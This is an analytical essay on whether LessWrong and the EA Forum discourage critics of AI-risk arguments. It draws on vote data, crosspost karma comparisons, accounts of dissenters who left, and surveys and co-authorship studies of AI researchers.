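The number of comments doesn't measure approval. "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" scored 111 points and drew 200 comments, while Muendel's post scored −8 and drew 24, so readers of both were willing to argue. The comments on the Mechanize essay were mixed. One reader replied that many arguments about future systems have to be logical rather than empirical, since the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Another thought the essay attacked a weak version of the argument, because an AI wouldn't need alien preferences to be dangerous.

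A LessWrong member posted a link to "The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers" and recommended it. They strongly disagreed with many parts but couldn't easily recall a better essay by an outsider. One commenter objected that the essay misread why people want to slow AI down, which is mostly to gain time for technical work rather than for building institutions. The discussion then moved on to whether a hundred years would be enough to solve alignment and which of the field's researchers count as geniuses, so rather little of it was about the essay.

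### How votes come to track agreement

In *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, a comment written before LessWrong had separate agreement votes, Habryka explained why he found it hard to vote simply for what he wanted to see more of. He often wanted to upvote a comment to encourage its writer, but also to downvote it because its argument had an important flaw that might mislead others. He thought many users upvoted what they agreed with, which gave arguments for existing beliefs "a strong advantage" and limited intellectual diversity on the site.

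Some users think votes should reflect agreement. When LessWrong introduced agreement votes for comments, one user complained that they had always voted by multiplying how glad they were that someone had written the comment by how much they agreed with it, which they considered the best guide to what others should read. This is reasonable, since few people would recommend an article they believe to be wrong. Another user said they would be extremely surprised if karma and agreement didn't go together in most cases, and offered to bet on it.

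Agreement can influence votes even when readers try to judge only quality. Suppose sound-looking arguments turn up for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a reader who is 95% sure that a claim is false reads a sound-looking argument for it. By Bayes' rule, the reader should give the claim a probability of 0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 17%, and should still be about 83% confident that the argument contains a mistake they haven't noticed. A reader who was already 95% sure that the claim is true will find the same argument convincing. Both readers are reasoning correctly, but if they vote according to how good they think the argument is, one will vote it up and the other may vote it down.

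This effect works against critics on a forum where most voters accept the AI risk argument. Weighted voting strengthens it if users with high karma are more likely to accept the argument. If early downvotes push a post off the front page, fewer of the readers who might have liked it will see it.

### Should posts have agreement votes?

LessWrong has agreement votes on comments but not on posts. In late 2025, during the discussion of the site's drift towards pessimism, a user asked a moderator whether the team had ever tried them on posts. The user believed that people were predictably downvoting posts they disagreed with. The user also suggested other remedies, such as asking voters to mark the passage they were reacting to.

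The moderator agreed that the site would tend towards evaporative cooling by default and that the team probably needed to deliberately counter it. But they thought, without much confidence, that agreement votes on posts would be "pretty bad". An agreement vote treats a text as a single true or false statement, which usually works for a short comment. The moderator thought it basically never works for a post, which may make a dozen claims. They also rejected requiring voters to give reasons. They thought people already downvoted too rarely and would do so even less if only downvoters had to explain themselves. If all voters had to, they thought voting would take more than ten times the effort and stop being a useful signal. Anonymous reactions to particular passages would have been closer to what the user wanted, but the moderator thought they would make an already complicated system worse.

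Another participant wanted an agreement score for whole posts, while accepting that it would be rather meaningless. They argued that people have a strong urge to cheer or boo and currently do so with karma. A separate button would give them another way to do this, so people with minority opinions would be less likely to end up with negative karma and leave. The user who had started the exchange added that karma already reduces a post to a single number.

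The participant's argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on the agreement score being informative. It does assume that people use the new button instead of the downvote, rather than using both. The moderator's objection would matter more if the score misled readers about what the audience believed.

*Forum update 10 new features Oct 2023* announced that readers of the EA Forum could now mark agreement or disagreement with posts anonymously, and add other reactions that show who made them. Earlier that year, in *Feedback requested*, a discussion of possible reactions, the user Isaac Dunn had the impression that people who disagreed with a whole post sometimes simply downvoted it. He also thought that agreeing with a whole post could make sense, for example when several arguments lead to one conclusion. One participant in the LessWrong exchange mentioned the EA Forum's change, but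 hadn't spent enough time there to know what difference it had made.

### The same post on two forums

Writers often publish the same text on the EA Forum and LessWrong, so the two audiences can be compared. An EA Forum user sorted 189 of these crossposts into six categories by topic and estimated how much LessWrong karma was associated with each point of EA Forum karma.

| Topic | LessWrong karma per 100 points on the EA Forum |
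|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 161 |
| AI safety, hypothetical | 151 |
| AI safety, practical | 97 |
| AI safety, factual | 81 |
| Maximisation | 43 |
| Other cause areas | 35 |

The model accounted for 59.4% of the variation in LessWrong karma, but its author warned that this figure means less than usual because the model has no intercept. It therefore assumes that a post with no karma on one site has none on the other. Its categories don't separate critics from believers, but it does provide a benchmark, since hypothetical posts about AI safety typically earn about 50% more karma on LessWrong than on the other site.

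Eleven sceptical essays and interviews appear on both tag lists because their writers posted them to both sites within a day or so. The same calculation can be done with these texts as a single category by multiplying each text's two scores, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of the squared EA Forum scores. This gives 150 LessWrong points per 100 on the EA Forum, almost exactly the figure for hypothetical AI safety posts in general. Compared with EA Forum voters, LessWrong voters therefore don't seem to be harder on these sceptical texts than on other hypothetical AI safety posts.

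This is only a rough check. Grace's post carries about 60% of the weight, and the result is about 180 without it and 130 without Pope's objections. The ratio also varies a lot from text to text. Pope's essay on evolution scored 214 on LessWrong and 43 on the EA Forum, while titotal's essay on why AI systems won't be fanatical maximisers scored 5 on LessWrong and 43 on the EA Forum. Each did better on the site where its writer was more established, which might be another sign that reputation matters. If both audiences marked sceptics down equally, the comparison wouldn't detect it.

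The crossposts also allow a crude test of whether agreement votes protect dissenting posts from downvotes. If they do, sceptical texts should have done better on the EA Forum, relative to LessWrong, after October 2023. The eight texts from before that date have 1.6 times as much total karma on LessWrong as on the EA Forum, and the three later ones have 1.1 times as much. The change is in the expected direction, but three texts are far too few to rely on. Someone with access to both sites' data could repeat the test with hundreds of crossposts.

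### The first comment

Early reactions might also influence later votes. In 2012 a LessWrong user noticed that the first comment under many of the site's highest-scoring posts began with the word "upvoted". Praise might attract votes, or good posts might attract both. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and long-standing contributor, tried to find out which in *LW anchoring experiment*. Gwern opened a second account and gave it a normal-looking history of comments and votes. After publishing a post, Gwern flipped a coin. On heads, the second account commented "Upvoted" with a stock reason such as "thorough citation of claims", and on tails it commented "Downvoted" with a stock reason such as "not enough math". The account didn't vote on the post. Gwern recorded the score a month later.

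Gwern also asked other frequent writers to do the same with their own posts. Gwern planned to run the experiment for a year but stopped after about six months, because he had lost interest and found it a burden to keep the second account looking genuine. Of the 17 posts covered by then, the eight with a positive first comment averaged 44 points, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21.

Much of the large difference comes from one post with 120 points. Without it, the average for the positive group falls to 33. A rank test, which limits the influence of extreme scores by comparing their order, gave a p-value of 0.11 with that post and 0.20 without it. Chance alone could easily produce either result. Another of Gwern's models gave tiny p-values, but they mean little because the model assumed that the variance of the scores would roughly equal their average, and it was about 7 times the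 average in one group and 29 times in the other. Gwern accepted that there might be no effect, and doubted that ten points or so would drive anyone off the site.

The votes on the planted comments gave a clearer result. The negative comments ended at about −6 on average and the positive ones at about zero, though both kinds were equally thoughtless. Gwern concluded that LessWrong was hostile to poorly thought-out criticism but not to "fluffy praise". This is more relevant to dissent than the anchoring result because it suggests that voters hold critical comments to a higher standard than flattering ones. But the comments criticised posts on all sorts of subjects, not AI risk, and voters may have found it rude for a stranger to announce a downvote for a flimsy reason. The site has also changed a lot since 2012.

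### Celebrated posts and the ones nobody remembers

Successful posts like Grace's and Pope's, which defenders of the forums often cite, are weak evidence of what usually happens to an outside critic. The invented figures below, for two forums over the same period, illustrate why.

| Invented example | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by inside dissenters | 20 | 20 |
| – scoring above 100 | 12 | 12 |
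| Posts by outside critics | 100 | 100 |
| – scoring above 100 | 3 | 3 |
| – scoring from 0 to 100 | 27 | 87 |
| – scoring below 0 | 70 | 10 |

Forum A and Forum B each have 15 celebrated dissenting posts, including three by outsiders. A defender of either forum could cite an equally impressive list, although users voted down 70% of outside critics on Forum A and only 10% on Forum B. Such lists suffer from survivorship bias because people remember and link to the successful posts, and few readers ever see a post with a score of −8. A critic could make the opposite mistake by presenting ten downvoted posts from Forum B as proof of hostility.

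The EA Forum's tag list has so few posts with negative scores that it looks more like Forum B. This is some evidence in the EA Forum's favour, particularly because people have tagged plenty of posts that scored close to zero. The evidence would be stronger if badly received posts were as likely to be tagged as popular ones, which is doubtful. LessWrong's list contains only one post with a negative score, a question about how the heads of AI companies respond to safety concerns. But LessWrong's moderators reject many weak posts before anyone can vote on them, so its list would probably contain few downvoted dissenting posts whether or not the voters are fair.

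Even Forum A might be treating critics fairly. If its users also voted down 70% of newcomers who accepted the AI risk argument, they would be harsh towards newcomers in general. A proper comparison therefore needs posts by both insiders and newcomers, and within each group, posts that accept the argument and posts that dispute it. Researchers would read and sort every post about AI risk from a given period, including untagged ones. They would then pair each dissenting post with one that accepts the argument, matching them on length, date, topic and the writer's karma. Graders from both camps would rate the quality of each post without seeing its author or score.

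If dissenting newcomers scored well below equally good newcomers who accept the argument, while dissenting insiders scored about as well as insiders who accept it, voters would be hardest on critics they don't know. If all newcomers scored badly, the cause would be unfamiliarity. On the EA Forum, researchers could also check whether readers who disagree with a post use the disagreement button without changing the post's karma.

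Scores in the better-received group of Gwern's experiment had a standard deviation of about 36 points. If scores in the study varied as much, it would need about 200 newcomers' posts on each side to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap. The EA Forum's list probably doesn't contain 200 sceptical posts by newcomers, so researchers would have to look for untagged ones, settle for detecting larger gaps or compare ranks instead of raw scores. They would also need the posts LessWrong refused, because a post that never appears has no score.

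## Accounts from people who left, cut back or stayed

Scores measure how readers received a post, but not whether its author minded or why some authors later stopped posting, which several people have explained publicly. Most of them were insiders with years on the forums, so their accounts are better evidence of how the forums lose existing members who dissent than of how outsiders fare.

### Rohin Shah and "viewpoint X"

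In 2019 Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, said he was discouraged from posting on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum because most of the audience seemed to share a set of assumptions he did not accept. Shah worked on AI safety and had written a series of posts on value learning, the problem of getting an AI to work out what people want. He first called the assumptions the "MIRI viewpoint", after Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but renamed them "viewpoint X" because he had not defined them precisely.

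Shah described people with viewpoint X as focused on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it. He said they expected any proposal to connect to a complete solution through a series of logical steps. They preferred exact precision to methods that still work despite some errors, and thought about AI the way security engineers think about attackers. Shah found much of this reasonable in moderation. He disagreed most with the emphasis on utility functions and on precision.

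When another user asked for evidence, Shah said that he saw the pattern in votes, posts and comments. The third chapter of his series contained the view he really wanted to convey, and he had written the first two to help viewpoint X readers see why someone might hold it. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than most of the rest. He also went through roughly the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum and, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, classified them all as viewpoint X. This is suggestive, but readers often drop out of a long series before the end, and Shah had not defined the boundaries of viewpoint X.

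Replying also took a lot of effort. During one public disagreement, Shah and the alignment researcher Alex Turner switched to private messages and, by Shah's estimate, understood each other about five times faster than they would have in comments. In private he only had to explain the points they disagreed on, rather than justify everything in some depth, as he felt he had to in a public comment. He didn't expect critical comments from some viewpoint X readers to be useful to him, but felt obliged to answer them anyway. When the other user advised him to stop feeling obliged, Shah agreed but said this was hard in practice.

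The lack of people close to his own view discouraged him most. He could talk to such people at CHAI, so he had little need of the forum. He wasn't sure it would help if regular readers took his view more seriously, since he expected them to misunderstand it at first. He still planned to keep posting. In this account, nobody was hostile and no moderator took action against him, but a researcher with less motivation to continue could easily have stopped posting for the same reasons.

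### Alex Turner leaves LessWrong

Turner, known on LessWrong as TurnTrout, wrote the well-received dissenting post "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong" in 2024. That November, he said in *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong. He wrote that the site and parts of the community around it fell short of his standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health". He put off a full explanation because he wanted the post to be a happy one.

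In the longer version that he published on the new site, TurnTrout made one specific complaint, about loose analogies in the community's arguments for AI risk. His example was the comparison with evolution, which Quintin Pope had also criticised. He asked by what mechanism it could be evidence of how hard AI is to align. He offered readers $50 for any analogy he had published since July 2022 that lacked such a mechanism. He was judging the forum by a quality standard, much as its moderators judge newcomers, and he thought the forum failed to meet it.

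Turner was already unhappy with LessWrong in late 2023, when the site's team invited users to say how they felt about it. He wrote that he slightly dreaded logging on and saw a lot of groupthink, though less of it than a year or two earlier. He worried that he would lose goodwill with the moderators by saying so, but he said that most of the problems came from the community and were outside the moderators' direct control.

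A less prominent user, who did not believe that a sufficiently capable AI would inevitably kill everyone, gave a similar account in the same discussion. They felt that regulars used to treat people who disagreed about the danger as "potential allies worth listening to". Now that AI had become an immediate concern, they sensed that nobody thought it worth talking to people who weren't already convinced. The user thought the regulars were probably right to spend their time on other things, and that they themselves were probably in the wrong place.

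Other answers were much more positive, and several respondents called LessWrong the best place for discussion online. Respondents often complained about the amount of writing about AI, which had led some users to hide the topic. That volume can put off people who believe in AI risk as well as sceptics.

Turner planned to keep posting copies of his work on LessWrong, but mostly not to read or answer comments there, and his own site has no comment section. LessWrong's readers can still find his arguments, but they can no longer expect him to reply to a good objection or change his mind publicly.

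### Two departures from the EA Forum

JWS, a pseudonymous EA Forum user, wrote a series of posts called "Against the overwhelming importance of AI Safety". Around mid-2025, in *On Stepping away from the Forum and "EA"*, JWS announced they would stop posting for the foreseeable future. They said the decision had less to do with the forum than with effective altruism as a whole. They no longer knew what the label meant, they weren't a utilitarian, and their friends weren't connected to the movement. They had become more involved in AI safety professionally, though they described their views on it as fairly unorthodox.

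One reason does concern the treatment of critics. JWS wrote that taking part had not made them happy in the previous six months, often because they saw criticism of effective altruism go unanswered. Their comment on titotal's critique of *AI 2027* helps explain this. JWS thought the two sides had too little data to settle their differences (one much-discussed graph had 11 data points), held fundamentally different worldviews and rarely talked to each other. JWS could see no way forward except to wait for events to show who was right, which left them "frustrated and demotivated". But they praised two of the scenario's authors for working with titotal in private and answering in good faith.

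Yarrow Bouchard announced an indefinite break from the EA Forum in late 2025 because taking part had become too unpleasant. She had been involved in effective altruism since about 2009, and deeply since 2015, but she thought the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2032 was well below one in a thousand. She also thought that the forum's discussion of human-level AI was completely broken and that people often failed to show ordinary kindness.

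Earlier she had complained about the forum's automatic rate limit, which she said allows users whose recent karma falls below a threshold only one comment a day until their new comments have earned 25 points. She thought a single comment that a few people disliked could trigger it. Because people downvote views they disagree with, she argued, the rule strongly discourages people from expressing unpopular opinions. She said she would rather accept the limit than delete a comment.

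Other users partly agreed. One called such a limit a soft suspension and wanted stronger safeguards before the forum applied it to established members. Another thought it unfair in her case. A third looked through the comments she complained about and thought that voters often objected to her reasoning, not just her conclusions. This user suggested friendlier phrasing and more context, but conceded that some voters downvote members of an "outgroup", especially when those people repeat arguments that effective altruists believe they have already refuted.

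In one checkable example, Bouchard said she had received downvotes for pointing out an error in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, and that the institute later accepted the point and revised its work. If so, voters marked down a correct and useful comment, though it was only one comment and they may have disliked its tone.

She also had a post that did well on the forum, an entry from May 2025 with rules of thumb for communicating clearly online, which scored 49. It appeared in *Yarrow's Quick takes* (Bouchard, 2023), a page of short posts that she has added to since 2023. Few people have a reason to disagree with advice on plain writing, so the contrast fits her theory about votes, but a difference in quality could also explain it.

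In July 2026 she was still asking people who wanted to take up her *Invitation for bets* to contact her on Substack or by email. In October she was back on the forum, offering to bet that Anthropic's 2027 revenue would fall far short of the figure some users expected. Announced departures can be temporary, and a count of departed critics in early 2026 would have wrongly included her.

### Pressure outside the forums

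Some critics describe pressure beyond moderation and voting on the forums. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. They were early-career researchers within the effective altruism community, and they criticised the whole field, not just work on AI risk. In an accompanying EA Forum post, Cremer wrote that the paper was the most emotionally draining they had ever written and that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it.

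The published text was version 28, and about 20 reviewers had read drafts. Cremer and Kemp had chosen around half of the reviewers for their expected scepticism. According to Cremer, some reviewers tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars privately warned her and Kemp that anyone who criticised effective altruism's central figures might be unable to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. She said that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with the movement.

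The account gives only one side and leaves room for other explanations. People who identify with effective altruism probably also know its literature better and might have found more to object to. Cremer acknowledged that many effective altruists had judged the paper on its arguments and improved it. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied under the post that the story pained him, and offered to help fund serious criticism. Other members thanked the pair privately but asked not to be named. If that is accurate, some people who agreed with the criticism kept quiet in public, and the forum's votes and moderation log do not record them.

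Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI startup Mechanize, has written about both hostility and indifference. In 2025 he complained on the EA Forum that a prominent member of the community had called him a "sellout and traitor" on X for co-founding the company. He still considered himself an effective altruist. He thought that slowing down AI had become a "sacred" value in much of the community, and compared some reactions to those of a cult. The insult was made outside the forum, and it was about his company rather than a forum post.

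Barnett gave a milder account on the EA Forum itself, in a discussion of whether sceptics faced "massive social pressure", a phrase he attributed to titotal. He said he did not think people had unfairly maligned or censored his views much, but they had largely ignored his arguments, which he considered unfortunate. A participant suggested his reputation for scepticism was misleading, because his estimates of the risk were fairly close to the community's median. Barnett answered that his values differed sharply from those of most people there. He would accept a noticeable increase in existential risk in exchange for faster progress in AI, and he didn't think humans needed to stay in control.

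Other evidence on his complaint about being ignored is mixed. Two readers took his views seriously when he argued on the EA Forum that people could align an AI slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to align the next. One cited an experiment in which such a chain of models helped on chess puzzles but not in training a chatbot. The other thanked him for "holding the pole" of his position. But a LessWrong user described the essay by Barnett and colleagues as a high-quality critique that they had not yet seen anyone share or discuss there.

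Vasco Grilo, who crossposted that essay to the EA Forum, is a dissenter who stayed. In the discussion of social pressure, he put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in a million, far lower than Barnett's estimate, and compared it to his chance of dying by lightning over the same period. He has not said publicly whether the atmosphere bothers him.

### The late-2025 exchange about evaporative cooling

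The most direct claim that LessWrong is losing critics of AI risk arguments came up in a discussion that Nathan Young started in *Nathan Young's Shortform*. He complained that an article honestly listing his thoughts about AI had −1 karma. He admitted that the article wasn't great, but thought a community that wanted people to think about AI should not punish them for doing so. It reminded him of being a Christian, when he could ask why the Bible was true but would get a stern look and a one-paragraph answer. The article was apparently *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, which he wrote in about 30 minutes. In it he lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to perhaps 1%, but still called AI "probably a very serious issue".

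Young then asked what would happen to a genuine critic who wrote in the open, carefully itemised form that the site asks for. Another user, who had complained of lower standards for pessimists, replied that more than one excellent critic of pessimism about AI had already cut back because posting on LessWrong was "grueling / unrewarding". The user also blamed the site's drift towards pessimism on personal networks, on people letting prominent pessimists be ruder than others, and on the prominence the site gave to work such as Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

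The moderator who conceded that the site tended towards evaporative cooling said the team already favoured new authors and people with new perspectives when choosing posts to feature, but that this didn't have a huge effect. They asked for more ideas, and asked the user to send them the critics' names privately so that they could judge how serious the loss was and what had caused it.

This testimony is useful because the moderator had no obvious reason to concede the point. But the critics did not speak for themselves, and the other user did not publicly name them or say how many there were or how much less they now wrote. The moderator agreed that there was a tendency but did not yet know the facts, and so asked for the critics' names.

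A moderate effect would be hard to notice early on. Suppose a forum has 80 members who accept the AI risk argument and 20 who dispute it, and nobody new joins. Each year 10% of the believers and 20% of the sceptics leave. In the first year four sceptics leave instead of the two expected at the believers' rate, a difference that could easily be chance. After five years about 47 believers and 6 or 7 sceptics remain, and the sceptics' share has fallen from 20% to 12%. If each departure makes the forum a little lonelier for those who remain, as Shah's account suggests, the sceptics' rate of leaving will also rise and their share will fall faster.

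### Believers leave too

People other than critics have also left LessWrong or cut back. In *sunwillrise's Shortform*, an anonymous user listed eleven well-known writers as having left or posting much less by 2025, though one of them, lsusr, had said goodbye only as an April Fool's joke. Of the other ten, Turner, Quintin Pope and Roko have written posts disputing the AI risk argument. The rest include Yudkowsky, Gwern and Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*.

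Gwern answered with his own reasons. He had built a website he could design as he liked, had more ideas than time, and got less out of arguing than when he started. He also thought LessWrong had narrowed its scope as its members came to expect advanced AI sooner, and its audience no longer seemed to be the kind of readers who would once have enjoyed his pages on cat psychology. Ruby, the LessWrong moderator, replied that the team had worked to keep the site's range, and that AI dominated because so many people had come to write about it. Gwern said he would be suspicious of any prolific writer who wrote as much there in 2025 as in 2015. He was more worried by the shortage of good new writers, which he saw across the internet.

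Another participant, Ben Pace, thought that any explanation should be compared with the simple alternative that most people do not keep blogging for ten years. If half of regular writers stop within ten years, at a steady rate, about 7% stop each year and about 29% stop within five years. A forum with ten prominent dissenters would then lose about three of them within five years, even if everyone treated them perfectly.

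It is unclear whether three dissenters among ten departed writers is a lot, because nobody has worked out what share of the site's prominent writers were dissenters. A random list of ten prominent writers would include at least three dissenters about 32% of the time if that share was 20%, and about 7% of the time if it was 10%. The list is also not random, because its author chose departed writers they missed.

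JWS made a comparable list for the EA Forum. It includes some of the movement's left-wing members, but also Habryka, who runs LessWrong and takes AI risk very seriously, and Nuño Sempere, whose sceptical post about AI had been very popular, so high karma evidently doesn't guarantee that a dissenter will stay. JWS linked the departures to a broader decline after the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. That decline would have driven people away whatever they thought about AI.

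### Sorting the reasons

The table sorts the reasons given in ten accounts, from Cremer and Kemp (counted as one account), Shah, Turner, the unconvinced LessWrong user from 2023, JWS, Barnett, Bouchard, Young, Gwern, and the unnamed critics in the late-2025 exchange. Most people gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Who gives it | Number of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator action | Bouchard (an automatic rate limit) | 1 |
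| Votes | Shah, Bouchard, Young | 3 |
| Hostility or pressure | Cremer and Kemp, Barnett, Bouchard | 3 |
| Arguing costs too much or brings too little | Shah, Gwern, the unnamed critics | 3 |
| Few like-minded people | Shah, the 2023 user, JWS | 3 |
| Others ignore criticism | JWS, Barnett | 2 |
| Low standards of discussion | Turner, Bouchard | 2 |
| A better outlet elsewhere | Gwern | 1 |
| Disagreement with the movement | JWS, Bouchard | 2 |

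Only Bouchard names moderation as a cause, and even in her case software applied the limit after other users had voted. When she left, she said her strongest reason was that taking part was unpleasant. Turner mostly excused the moderators, and Barnett largely denied that anyone had censored him. Moderation therefore looks like a minor cause of established members leaving or cutting back.

The same count is poor evidence of how many newcomers the moderators turn away, because the table includes only people who could already post, not those whose first posts LessWrong refused. Even if the ten accounts were a random sample of established dissenters, a result of one in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from nearly zero to about 45%.

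People's explanations of their own departures are also incomplete. Someone who wants to leave politely may mention other projects and omit a quarrel, while someone who has just had a bad week may blame the forum for a decision they had been considering for years. People with a minority view are also likely to feel pressure wherever they go. In the discussion with Barnett, one user compared this to a debate in which most people favour a minimum wage of $15 an hour, and those who want $0 and those who want $40 may both feel unfairly treated. A strong believer in AI risk might feel the same among AI engineers.

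A better test would start with everyone who posted regularly in a given year and sort them by what they had written about AI risk. Researchers would pair dissenters with believers who had similar karma and posted about as often, then check who was still active two years later. If 80% of believers and 60% of dissenters stayed, they would need about 80 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be hard to find 80 established dissenters, at least on LessWrong. The result would show only whether dissenters leave faster, so researchers would have to ask those who left why, including those who didn't post a farewell.

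Even that study would miss some potential critics who never joined a forum and so had no reason to write a farewell post. In 2019 Shah mentioned machine learning researchers who cared about safety and understood viewpoint X, but chose not to engage with it because they did not think it would be productive or valuable.

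## Researchers who never joined: surveys, interviews and co-authorship data

The researchers Shah mentioned knew the forums' way of thinking before they decided not to argue with it. Many people who work in AI have probably never learned it. Surveys, interviews and publication records give some idea of how many know the AI risk argument, and what might keep critics away before any moderator reads their work.

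### How well researchers know the argument

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they believed about catastrophic risk and how well they knew the ideas behind it. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest were mainly doctoral students, plus some fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. Of those emailed, 111 (about 10%) replied, and 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire.

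The table gives the share of respondents who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | All | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with almost any goal tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
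| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of modelling variables that depend on their neighbours | 41% | 44% |

The first four concepts come from AI safety and the last two from ordinary machine learning. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence, a central step in the AI risk argument, well or fairly well. But about two in five respondents were just as unfamiliar with the two machine learning terms, so even experts often don't know a specialist phrase. Some also knew the idea without the name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

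Academics who don't recognise the term "instrumental convergence" have probably spent little time on LessWrong, so its moderators are unlikely to be the reason for their absence. But LessWrong rejects posts as "101-level" when the writer seems not to know the standard ideas, so many of these academics would struggle to get a first post accepted.

Many of the respondents were sceptics. Some 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have thought the risks overstated but still worth researchers' concern. Their scepticism is milder than that of the forums' best-known critics.

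Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, 15% believed we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the link is weaker for other beliefs. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

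Part of that correlation probably comes from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the concepts and mostly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. There were few of them, probably about eight, since the occupation shares Field gives fit a total of 86 people rather than 111. The causation could also run the other way, because people who find an argument implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Some respondents also wrote objections that more reading might not remove. One considered corporations using AI unethically a more pressing risk than an evil AI, and another complained that the passage they had read extrapolated naively from data points.

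Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not show that the passages had caused the shift. With only about 22 readers per passage, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

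Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, researchers in general know less about the concepts than the table suggests. Field did not report whether any respondents had read the forums, tried to post there or had a post refused.

The project page *Interviews* reports that Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The conversations covered the alignment problem and the incentives an AI might have to resist correction. When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

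That figure relies on people's own reports, and the interviewees had all agreed to talk. Opinions about AI have also changed a lot since 2022. Still, most of these researchers had not sought out the subject, and they were willing to discuss it when asked. Field, who drew the survey's statements from 42 of the transcripts, adds that the interviewees preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. A site full of long conceptual essays might put such readers off regardless of how it was moderated.

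### Two fields that seldom publish together

Publication records cover many more people than either project. To measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and passed a check by a language model. They labeled papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They labeled authors the same way, based on all their papers.

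Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51% would have stayed within one, so the separation is real but smaller than the 83.1% figure suggests on its own. The 51% estimate comes from the published percentages, which imply that for every 100 collaborations between two safety authors there were about 36 between a safety author and an ethics author, and about 77 between two ethics authors.

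The numbers in this calculation fit together exactly if the network contains only safety and ethics authors, so the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one field. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed. If the calculation leaves them out, the headline figure excludes the half of the network most likely to work across the two fields. However, the labels exaggerate how much mixing there is, since someone with nine safety papers and a tenth that mentions fairness counts as mixed.

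Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. When they randomly shuffled the field labels among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from having some very prolific authors. Their better evidence for a gap is that chains of up to five shared papers connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

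LessWrong's moderators have no say in what these conferences accept, yet the two groups rarely write papers together there. Forum rules therefore can't be the main reason for the distance between them, and it would be surprising if the same people gathered on LessWrong instead. But the conference data don't show whether the rules widen that distance on the forums.

Subject matter is not the main thing separating AI ethics and AI safety researchers. In the March 2026 version of *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers. Both fields worked on explaining how AI systems reach decisions, on unreliable benchmarks and on weak governance. The papers' wording grew more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers.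 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making all abstracts sound similar.

They also found that ethics papers often involve the people a system affects in designing or judging it, while safety papers almost never do. Someone trained in ethics research may therefore find a forum essay about hypothetical agents unconvincing because of its method, not its conclusion.

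In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community stays cohesive, examining four areas where it builds membership and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They illustrate the process with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and is led by them to choose a career in AI. In their account, the forums recruit and train people as well as hosting arguments.

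A sceptic has no comparable path into the forums. Personal ties also matter. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that people he already knew were much easier to deal with than "a random person from the internet". His reason was efficiency rather than hostility, but the preference still favours insiders.

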